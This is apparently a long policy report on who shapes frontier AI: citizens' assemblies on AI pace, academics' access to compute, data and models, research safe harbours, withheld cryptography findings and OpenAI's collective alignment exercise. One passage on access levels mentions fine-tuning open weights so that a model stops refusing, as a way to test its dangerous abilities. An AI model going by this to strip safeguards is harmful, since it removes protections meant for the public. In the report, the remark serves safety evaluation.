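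People therefore cared more about who was in charge than about any single risk, at least in 2023. This may partly reflect the wording, because nearly everyone can support "oversight" without agreeing on what it should prevent. A ranking can put misuse above job losses, but it can't establish how much misuse is too much.

The moderators also removed one participant's statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. They took it out before anybody could vote on it, as something they could not act on. That was reasonable for a project meant to advise a company that builds AI. But 12 per cent of Americans in the 2026 CBS poll wanted companies to stop development, and a process with the same rule would not have recorded their view.

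Six participants then met OpenAI at a roundtable. One said satellite navigation had made people stop remembering routes, and she saw ChatGPT having a similar effect on her own thinking. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended tests for overreliance, monitoring of models after release, and permanent forums for public input. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to its existing programmes. Nobody had asked OpenAI to change a threshold or delay a model, and it did not promise to do either.

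Larger exercises have mostly dealt with how a chatbot should behave. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000. Participants in the later forums discussed topics such as how long a chatbot should keep data and how it should treat cultural differences, according to Landemore. More recently, over one week, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviewees all used Anthropic's product already and did not talk to one another.

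The newest official exercise is Engaged California, which Noema describes as an AI-assisted platform run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, where residents deliberate about the effects of AI on work and society. Work is a natural subject for a state government, and residents have direct experience of it, but discussing these effects is very different from asking which abilities a developer should withhold.

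### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose that citizens decide how fast frontier AI should advance. They published the proposal in September, eleven days after Amodei called for a slowdown. By then *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because American companies are racing each other while the United States races China. The fear that China will win is the main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the race with China would remove the best excuse for the race among American companies.

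Landemore and Tang think such races are more like a stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma many people compare them to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which game theorists take from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a certain but meagre meal, the stag escapes. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that the others will.

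Some invented numbers show what depends on this. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so holding back is better when p is more than two-thirds. If the country thinks there is an even chance that its rival will cheat, it races, although both countries would prefer to hold back together. If better information makes it 80 per cent confident that the rival will hold back, it holds back without being forced to.

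More players make this harder. A company with five rivals needs all of them to hold back. If each is 90 per cent likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent, so the company races. To hold back, it would have to be about 92 per cent sure of each rival.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the way out is assurance rather than coercion, which requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Embedded evaluators have begun to supply the verification. But evaluators whom a company invites, and who judge it against its own thresholds, cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. A citizens' assembly that belonged to neither the companies nor any state might reassure them.

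The argument depends on the payoff for winning the race alone, shown in the bottom left of the table. If it were 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of p, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests he would put a higher value on winning. People who agree with him would first need to hear why victory is dangerous. An assembly might help persuade them, but it would then be doing more than serving as a witness.

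It is also unclear how much ordinary citizens could witness. They could not tell from looking at a training run whether a developer had exceeded an agreed pace. They would have to rely on evaluators, whose reports the companies can now redact. The assembly could make that evidence more independent, for instance by choosing the evaluators or by hearing from Chinese and American evaluators together, but it could not replace the evaluators.

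### Who would sit in it, and what they would hear

Landemore and Tang want the assembly to represent the diversity of humanity. They and Sorota had earlier argued for choosing members by lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). A worldwide lottery is feasible. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change drew 100 locations at random, giving populous areas a better chance. Local organisations then recruited residents, and a second lottery picked the members from among them. The members deliberated online for 68 hours.

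In an assembly of 100 with seats in proportion to population, India and China would have about 17 or 18 each and the United States would have 4. That is fair to the people who would suffer from a disaster, but it might make the assembly less credible in Washington, where officials would probably ask whether the Chinese members could speak freely. An assembly acting as a witness has to satisfy the parties to the AI race, and they might not pick a representative sample of the world.

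In Landemore's plan from August, the companies' chatbots would first ask people all over the world what AI should do and never do, and the organisers would report the answers by region as well as in total. She expects real differences, such as more weight on individual privacy in the West and more on development and control of data in Africa and India. People would then discuss the results online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace what came before. Its members would begin with the arguments of earlier participants as well as those of experts.

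Whoever writes the briefing can still steer the outcome. An assembly that heard eight biosecurity researchers would probably choose a stricter limit than one that heard eight cancer researchers. In the exercise with OpenAI, the organisers wrote two-thirds of the statements and designed them to suit the tests they hoped to develop. If chatbots summarised the public's views on how fast AI companies should move, those same companies would own the chatbots.

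One of Landemore's answers is to have several models from different companies debate, which would leave a record of the positions each took and abandoned. She concedes that a few companies would still control all the models. Her main safeguard is to have people check and correct the summaries in the later stages. She also wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, so that a process begun by technology companies does not end up belonging to them. An obvious addition would be to let the opposing sides approve the list of witnesses, or at least add to it.

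### Which parts of a limit an assembly could decide

If citizens are not asked to do the technical work, the objection that capability limits are too technical for them is much weaker. In the August blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to stating a society's values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions respected those values. They are badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which requires specialists and speed and may involve information too dangerous to share. They are also too slow to choose a response in an emergency, but they can decide in advance what officials may and may not do in one.

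In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the confidence interval from the main benchmark calculation, read loosely, implies a chance of a little over one in three that the company's progress had more than doubled in speed. METR cannot determine from its technical expertise whether that chance should trigger a response. An assembly could decide beforehand how likely it must be that a developer has crossed a threshold before the developer has to act. Anthropic would have had to act if the assembly had chosen 25 per cent, but could have carried on if it had chosen 50 per cent. Members would need to understand the consequences of each kind of mistake, but not how to measure research productivity.

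Citizens have chosen numerical limits on a medical and moral question before. In 2017, members of Ireland's citizens' assembly heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, then voted on how many weeks into a pregnancy abortion should be legal for each of a list of reasons. The following year, voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum, and parliament set a limit of 12 weeks for most cases.

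France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which both Landemore and Xiyue cite, is an imperfect precedent for an assembly on AI. The government gave its 150 members a target of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked them how to reach it fairly. An assembly on AI would choose the limit itself and leave the means to specialists.

A limit for AI is also harder to define than one for abortion. The Irish assembly's members understood limits set in weeks of pregnancy, and doctors broadly agreed on the facts. A threshold for AI depends on tests that developers replace every few months, and experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude. An assembly could state in general terms how much risk it would tolerate, but experts could disagree about whether a given model exceeded that level. This would still be progress, because companies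 currently decide both how much risk is acceptable and whether their models exceed it.

### Speed, enforcement and refusal

Landemore thinks the chatbot consultation could produce a draft within months, while the full process would take several years. The quick version would involve less deliberation, and even it might arrive late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could take over much of the internet. She replies that a rough draft is better than nothing if time turns out to be short.

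She defends the draft's limited legitimacy by comparing it to early democratic constitutions, most of which were written by men for men. Later generations kept them and corrected the exclusion. The comparison works for a statement of principles but less well for a capability limit, because people left out of the consultation cannot correct a limit after it has failed to prevent a catastrophe.

Xiyue's idea of setting bounds in advance deals with speed better. For example, an assembly could take months to agree on a rule that lets officials suspend a model for 30 days if there is good evidence that it has attacked outside systems. Officials could then apply the rule in an afternoon, and the assembly could review each suspension when it is over.

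No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many of its signatories violate it daily. She expects that those who refused to take part would lose diplomatic credibility and access to joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power.

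Some of these penalties would hurt a small country or a new company. They are less convincing against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and do much of the safety research, and which could hardly be shut out of its own industry. Reputation also works slowly. Cooperation in a stag hunt requires confidence that the other side will cooperate, and a norm that takes decades to gain force would not give the Chinese government much confidence about what American developers will be doing next spring.

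The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, so refusal is a real possibility. Governments can also welcome an assembly and then ignore part of what it recommends. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 himself, and his government weakened many others, even though it had set up the assembly, paid for it and supported its aim. Landemore asks governments to commit in advance to acting on the results, which would help if they agreed. If they did not, the assembly would have to work through public opinion, and voters who rank AI last out of 13 issues may not punish anyone for ignoring the assembly.

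### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The idea of a global assembly on AI predates the current alarm. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several designs. In one, a network of partners would hold local dialogues on a common plan. In another, an expert group would pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI, so a standing assembly on climate change might consider AI's environmental effects. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argued that an assembly involving millions of people could counter the race between nations. They noted that one was already being set up, though it would begin with climate.

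The UN now has institutions that could host such an assembly. All 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue is meant to build agreement between countries.

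A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of this system. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly, and organisations in India, Uganda and elsewhere, with Connected by Data as the interim secretariat. AI governance that leaves out the people it affects will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash, according to the summary of the campaign's white paper in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The campaign held events in Geneva around the paper's launch in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue later that month. In September it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

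This is slower and more modest than what Landemore and Tang propose. A community in Kampala or Delhi could use the toolkit to decide what it wanted from AI in its schools and clinics, and a citizens' track could bring its conclusions to diplomats. The diplomats could ignore them, and the Dialogue has no authority to decide when a developer must stop.

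## What keeps academic researchers away from frontier decisions?

An assembly that set limits on AI would need advice from experts who do not work for AI companies, and universities are the obvious place to find them. Academics have measured models' opinions, built Apertus and chaired groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice. But they have no regular role in deciding what data a leading company trains its next model on, or whether that model is too dangerous to release.

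### Computing power

In 2024 Princeton University bought 300 Nvidia H100 chips for its language model researchers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of that year and about 1.7 million a year later. Epoch AI, which published the estimates and tracks the computing power behind AI, calls them tentative, but even a large error would leave Princeton far behind.

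Governments own bigger machines. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 24,000 comparable chips, but climate modellers, physicists and other researchers share them. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 940 septillion calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest figure for any model (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). With its chips running at 35 per cent of their peak speed, JUPITER would need more than three and a half years to do that many calculations, even if it did nothing else. Training the larger Apertus model took roughly 1/150 as many.

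The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final runs for models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and other research. A university that could pay for one big run would still lack the experiments companies use to decide what to run, and it would also need research staff. In an earlier study of training costs, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model.

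The main American remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners. The agency is setting up an operations centre in San Diego to run NAIRR.

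One of those partners, the cloud company Voltage Park, pledged a million hours of H100 time. Shared equally among 800 projects, that would give each about a week on a server with eight chips. OpenAI could have used up the donation in 35 minutes with the chips it had at the end of 2025. Researchers can still do useful work with such amounts. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that found AI could untie simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex.

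Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* argues that a researcher at a regional university did not know where to apply, had nobody to ask when a job failed, and could not be sure the scheme would last. It says these problems, not chips, were always NAIRR's real constraint. The operations centre, which has a $35 million award, should help with all three. Fixing them is probably the right priority for hundreds of small studies, but it won't let anyone test a data mixture at frontier scale.

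Small tests may help predict which training data will work better for larger models. In 2025 Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, trained models of several sizes on 25 different corpora. When they compared two corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time. A professor with modest resources could give a developer a reasonable first opinion on which of two corpora to prefer. But nobody outside the companies can check whether the same ranking holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

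Computing power matters less for decisions about limits, because testing a finished model takes far less of it than training one. To run those tests, academics mainly need access to the model.

### What outsiders can learn about the corpus

Academics cannot criticise a data mixture they have never seen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

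The fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a large company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models.

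The EU's AI Act now requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In the summary, providers must name the main public datasets, state whether the developer used licensed, synthetic or user data, describe the languages covered, and list the web domains that supplied the most text. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

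A researcher who wanted to know how well a corpus covered Romansh would still learn little. Developers must name only the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, and most Romansh websites are small enough to fall below that cut. The template does not require developers to report how much text came from each domain or how many times the model processed it. For the total amount of text, they pick one of three bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Apertus, trained on 15 trillion, would fall in the same band as a model trained on 60 trillion. Developers can also keep their quality filters private, even though these can remove far more of one group's writing than another's.

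Developers also publish the summary when they release the model, too late to change its training data. The summary is more useful to a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer copied her site than to a linguist who wants to influence the mix of training data.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest social media platforms to study risks to society. A similar right for training data could let a linguist count the Romansh pages in a corpus without the developer having to publish them.

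### Three levels of access to a model

What researchers can find out about a model also depends on how they reach it.

| Access | What researchers can study | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as a chatbot or paid programming access | Answers, refusals, biases and performance on tests | The model's internal workings, its abilities without safeguards, and anything unreleased |
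| Downloadable weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Internal workings, the effect of further training, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards | Usually the training corpus, and the most capable models |
| Inside the company | Training data, earlier versions, unreleased models, and versions without safeguards | Whatever the company chooses to withhold |

Much of the research on models' opinions needed only the public interface, because it studies the answers that users receive. But a company can change or withdraw its model at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a coding model that researchers had used in roughly a hundred papers. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them.

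The public interface is also a poor way to measure a model's danger. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or a safeguard blocked the answer. With the weights, she could train the model to stop refusing and then ask again. She can do this with DeepSeek's models but not with Claude or ChatGPT. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged DeepSeek's models to be "not too far behind" in quality, so she may learn something about the leading models from her results, though the safeguards and training differ.

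Companies set capability limits before release, so a researcher who gets access on release day is too late to affect the decision. Embedded evaluators have earlier access, but they come from a few specialist organisations that the company picks.

### Bans and lawsuits

Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour often have to make the same requests a criminal would. Someone testing whether a model will help with fraud may ask it to hundreds of times, and the company's software may close their account. Terms of use commonly forbid getting around safeguards. Some also forbid using a model's answers to build a competing model, which could affect a university team that wants to train an open chatbot.

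In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills, and the company banned him. Its terms also warned that it would collect from users any money their copyright infringement cost it. Language model developers have mostly been less combative, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on an account has good reason to avoid the tests most likely to get it banned.

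In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbour" for researchers. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, for example by reporting a flaw before publishing it, and would also protect their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers beforehand, and anyone a company banned could appeal. More than 350 people signed a letter of support.

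In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access to their own systems. Unless legislators pass a new law, researchers' access will depend largely on those companies.

A safe harbour could protect fraudsters who claim to be researchers. Vouching for researchers in advance prevents most of this abuse, but it excludes independent testers like Southen, who have no university to vouch for them. The ability to appeal a ban would serve them better.

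### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

Companies withhold information to protect trade secrets or to prevent public harm, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies. A data mixture is mainly a trade secret, and leaking it would probably not harm the public. When California passed a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, xAI sued, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets.

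Companies do reveal commercial information when they have to. Anthropic had to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before selling shares to the public. The filing put its spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Denain and Wu took their figures for two Chinese developers from similar filings. Investors have a legal right to this information because their money is at risk, but academics studying risks to everybody else have no equivalent right.

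Findings are harder to judge when companies withhold them for safety. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which amounts to a capability limit.

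This secrecy is reasonable because banks and hospitals cannot replace their encryption quickly, and a published method would help attackers first. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

The government's part is disputed. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) disputes reports that it asked for a pause. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government is already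 enforcing capability limits that no academic can examine, using unpublished criteria.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should take care over how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use. But she argues that cryptography is strong because independent experts have openly tried to break it for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She believes a pause would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers would recognise the argument.

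The companies cite her in their statement and agree with her that the research should continue. But she wants AI companies and security agencies to coordinate with the cryptographic research community, while the statement describes consulting only the government. Outside cryptographers therefore cannot check whether the weaknesses are as limited as the companies believe.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had published other AI-assisted research, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. Because the work was public, Goldwasser could read it and explain that the proposed attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. Anthropic could publish safely because the attack was impractical. For the withheld findings, a few academic cryptographers could read the methods in confidence and publish only their opinion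 of the danger.

Setting a date for reconsidering the secrecy would also help keep a justified delay from becoming permanent. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days before they publish. Replacing encryption takes much longer, and an attacker who has recorded old messages could still decode them afterwards, so the right period might be years.

### Who pays the researchers

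Academics who do get access may depend on the companies they study. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Public schemes don't remove the problem entirely, since OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia are among NAIRR's partners.

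Many academics also have their own companies. Fei-Fei Li was running an AI start-up, World Labs, while she helped lead the expert group behind California's SB 53. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the Transparency Index, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open models. There is no sign that either interest changed their conclusions, and people who have built AI systems often understand them better. But a government that wants an expert with no stake in the industry has fewer to choose from than it might expect.

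The best evidence that funding influences research comes from medicine. A Cochrane review in 2017 found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. Sponsors can produce this effect by choosing which questions to fund, without anyone falsifying results. An AI company might fund research on making safeguards more reliable but not a study of whether it should have released the model.

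Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Joining a company is probably the surest way for an academic to influence its decisions, but she then does so as an employee. Those who stay in academia may also hold back from criticising a company where they or their students hope to work.

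BCG, a consulting firm, advises universities to become "indispensable partners to industry" and use company partnerships to fund their next round of research. This would ease academics' shortage of chips but make them more dependent on companies. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution in the United States, offers a better model. Since 1980 the government and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget, and the institute chooses the research. AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing which academics it supported.

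### What a company could change cheaply

The barriers affect different decisions, and a developer would lose more by removing some than others. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Barrier | Effect on influence over data | Effect on influence over limits | Cost to a developer of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of computing power | Large, because academics cannot test mixtures at full scale | Small | High |
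| Secret corpora and filters | Very large | Moderate, because developers can set limits by removing text | Low for broad shares, higher for the full recipe |
| No access before release | Small | Very large | Moderate, mainly for security and staff time |
| Account bans and legal threats | Small | Large | Low |
| Findings withheld for safety | Small | Large | Low if a few vetted academics can read them, high if everyone can |
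| Dependence on company money | Moderate | Large | Low, if the company gives the same money through an independent fund |

Sharing chips would be expensive. One per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would provide about 150 million H100-hours a year, or 150 times Voltage Park's donation. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for similar chips, those hours would be worth roughly $220 million to $450 million. A company might reasonably refuse to give them away, and a government that wanted academics to have such resources would have to pay for them.

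Publishing the share of the corpus in each language and from each broad kind of source would take almost no extra work, because developers already choose or measure these shares. Rivals would learn something, but much less than they would from the filters and the results of the trial runs. If the company shared the planned figures before pretraining, linguists could comment while the corpus could still change. A safe harbour would require some lawyers' time and an appeals process. Developers have weaker excuses for refusing these two requests than for refusing to provide chips or pre-release access, which raise real concerns about cost and security.

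## Why do companies rarely give the public or civil society a binding say?

Academics mainly ask developers for information and access, which a company can grant and still make every decision itself. A binding say for the public or civil society would take some decisions away from the company. So far, no frontier developer has gone beyond consultation over its models.

### What company staff reported

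For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts about the obstacles to public participation. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of the interviewees were already interested in public participation, but few could describe a project they had run themselves. When companies did involve outsiders, they usually consulted experts about a product's design. A few publicly known projects were more ambitious. DeepMind had worked with the Royal Society of Arts on a citizens' jury about algorithmic decisions, and Meta with the Behavioural Insights Team on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation.

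The interviewees described five obstacles:

- **Cost.** Companies have to build relationships with people before asking them for anything, and many staff had no training in how to do it. One interviewee thought that making language models truthful was a higher priority.
- **Scattered responsibility.** Nobody clearly owned the work or got credit for it, and overstretched staff did not find colleagues who had tried it before.
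- **Fear of exploitation.** Staff worried about using people from marginalised groups to make a product look fair. After one project, a company told an interviewee to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.
- **Weak incentives.** The same interviewee said that five years of bad headlines had not affected share prices or revenue. Another thought that publishing the methods could give away intellectual property.
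- **Unclear context.** Teams working on a particular product could ask people clear questions. When one company gathered members of the public to discuss AI models in general, the discussion lacked focus and the company saw no useful result.

The sample is small and comes entirely from North America and Europe, and the interviews ended soon after ChatGPT appeared. Because the interviewees favoured participation, they may also have blamed their employers too readily. But some later research supports them. Delgado and colleagues reviewed about 80 papers on participatory AI in 2023 and found that most projects only consulted people. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Lupetti and colleagues that the work still falls on individuals who put in their own time and money.

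The cost of running a citizens' assembly is a weak excuse for companies that train frontier models not to give the public a binding say. Paying 100 members $200 a day for eight days would come to $160,000. Experts, organisers and travel could raise the total to $1.6 million, which would still be tiny compared with OpenAI's spending on computing. Staff time and delay are more expensive, and having to obey a decision the company dislikes could cost far more than either.

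### OpenAI asks 1,000 people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company did with the public's answers. In a five-step project, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its written principles, the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya.

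1. **Requests.** OpenAI used a model to write requests on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.
2. **Ranking.** Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own.
3. **Comparison.** OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec.
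4. **Proposals.** The team looked for the biggest differences between the two sets of rankings and drafted changes to the Spec. A researcher wrote some of them. For others, a model suggested changes, and software kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'.
5. **Review.** OpenAI's staff adopted, postponed or refused each proposal.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Nobody asked them to read the Model Spec, so the figure doesn't measure approval of it. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings might often have matched people's even without the Spec. If they would have matched 75 per cent of the time anyway, the Spec would account for only five percentage points. OpenAI could check by having the model rank the answers again without the Spec, or with a deliberately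 different one. The company chose contested subjects, though, so agreement on ordinary requests may well be higher.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because campaigns could use it to target individuals on a huge scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change to do more research and product development.

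The refusal on political content is defensible. A single request for a letter to persuade a neighbour may seem harmless, but the company has to consider a campaign that sends a million such letters. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each case in isolation, but it could have explained the danger to them and asked again. It did not show them the final proposals, and it accepts that it may have misread what they wanted.

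| Step | What participants decided | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Whether to accept | Whom to invite, and that everyone must read English |
| Requests and answers | Nothing | Which ones people would see |
| Judging | How to rank the answers, and why | How a model would interpret the Spec |
| Drafting changes | Nothing | What each proposal would contain |
| Approval | Nothing | Which proposals to adopt |

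The English requirement excluded most of the world's population, though participants could write their explanations in their own language. OpenAI evidently could show people proposed rules, because it had reported in February 2025 that about 1,000 people in its pilot studies were reviewing them as well as the models' behaviour.

Participants also had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The rules at the top, which neither users nor businesses can override, include those against helping to cause a catastrophe. The project did not cover the training corpus or the Preparedness Framework, a separate document that contains the capability thresholds.

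OpenAI overcame some of the obstacles that company staff had described three years earlier. It gave a research team responsibility for the project, asked about specific conversations instead of AI in general, and published its data, methods and limitations. But it kept the final decision for itself, as Anthropic had done in Collective Constitutional AI.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published a follow-up, *CoVal*, with about 15,000 of the criteria, covering 986 requests, after using software to remove unclear, contradictory or irrelevant ones. They also made a shorter version with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion for Islamic context and another against religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version includes a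 neutral tone but leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They then had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers offer the criteria mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and they could help OpenAI find out why people dislike an answer. The participants again ranked answers and did not vote on the rules.

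### A model for everybody has no particular public

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that better surveys would not solve the whole problem. They reviewed how developers and researchers had involved outsiders in general-purpose models, including through human ratings, rules written by the public, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. In nearly all of these cases, the developer kept control of the decisions. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

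One reason is that companies have little to gain from sharing control. They answer mainly to shareholders and usually aren't liable for what other people do with their products. Working closely with an advocacy group also gives that group more opportunities to criticise the company in public.

The other reason is that a general-purpose model has no defined set of affected people. When a hospital buys software to schedule operations, its managers can find the patients, nurses and surgeons the software will affect. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or for what, so it has to ask people abstract questions. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a school teacher. Anthropic's exercise might ask her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey its intentions clearly, but she would have far more to contribute if asked about the risks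 of an AI tutor in her own classroom.

This argument is strongest for a chatbot's everyday behaviour. It is weaker for training data, because a developer that wants advice on Welsh text can find Welsh speakers. It is also weaker for limits on dangerous abilities, because the developer could sample the whole population. Parliaments also pass general laws without knowing whom each one will affect. The difficulty is a good reason to ask more concrete questions, but it does not by itself justify leaving every decision to the company.

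Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer between the general model and its applications. They call it a "subfloor", after the level surface that carpenters lay over a building's foundation. It would consist of shared data, tests and rules for one field. Non-profits, unions, local governments or similar bodies would be in charge of it. They sketch three hypothetical cases of how this could work.

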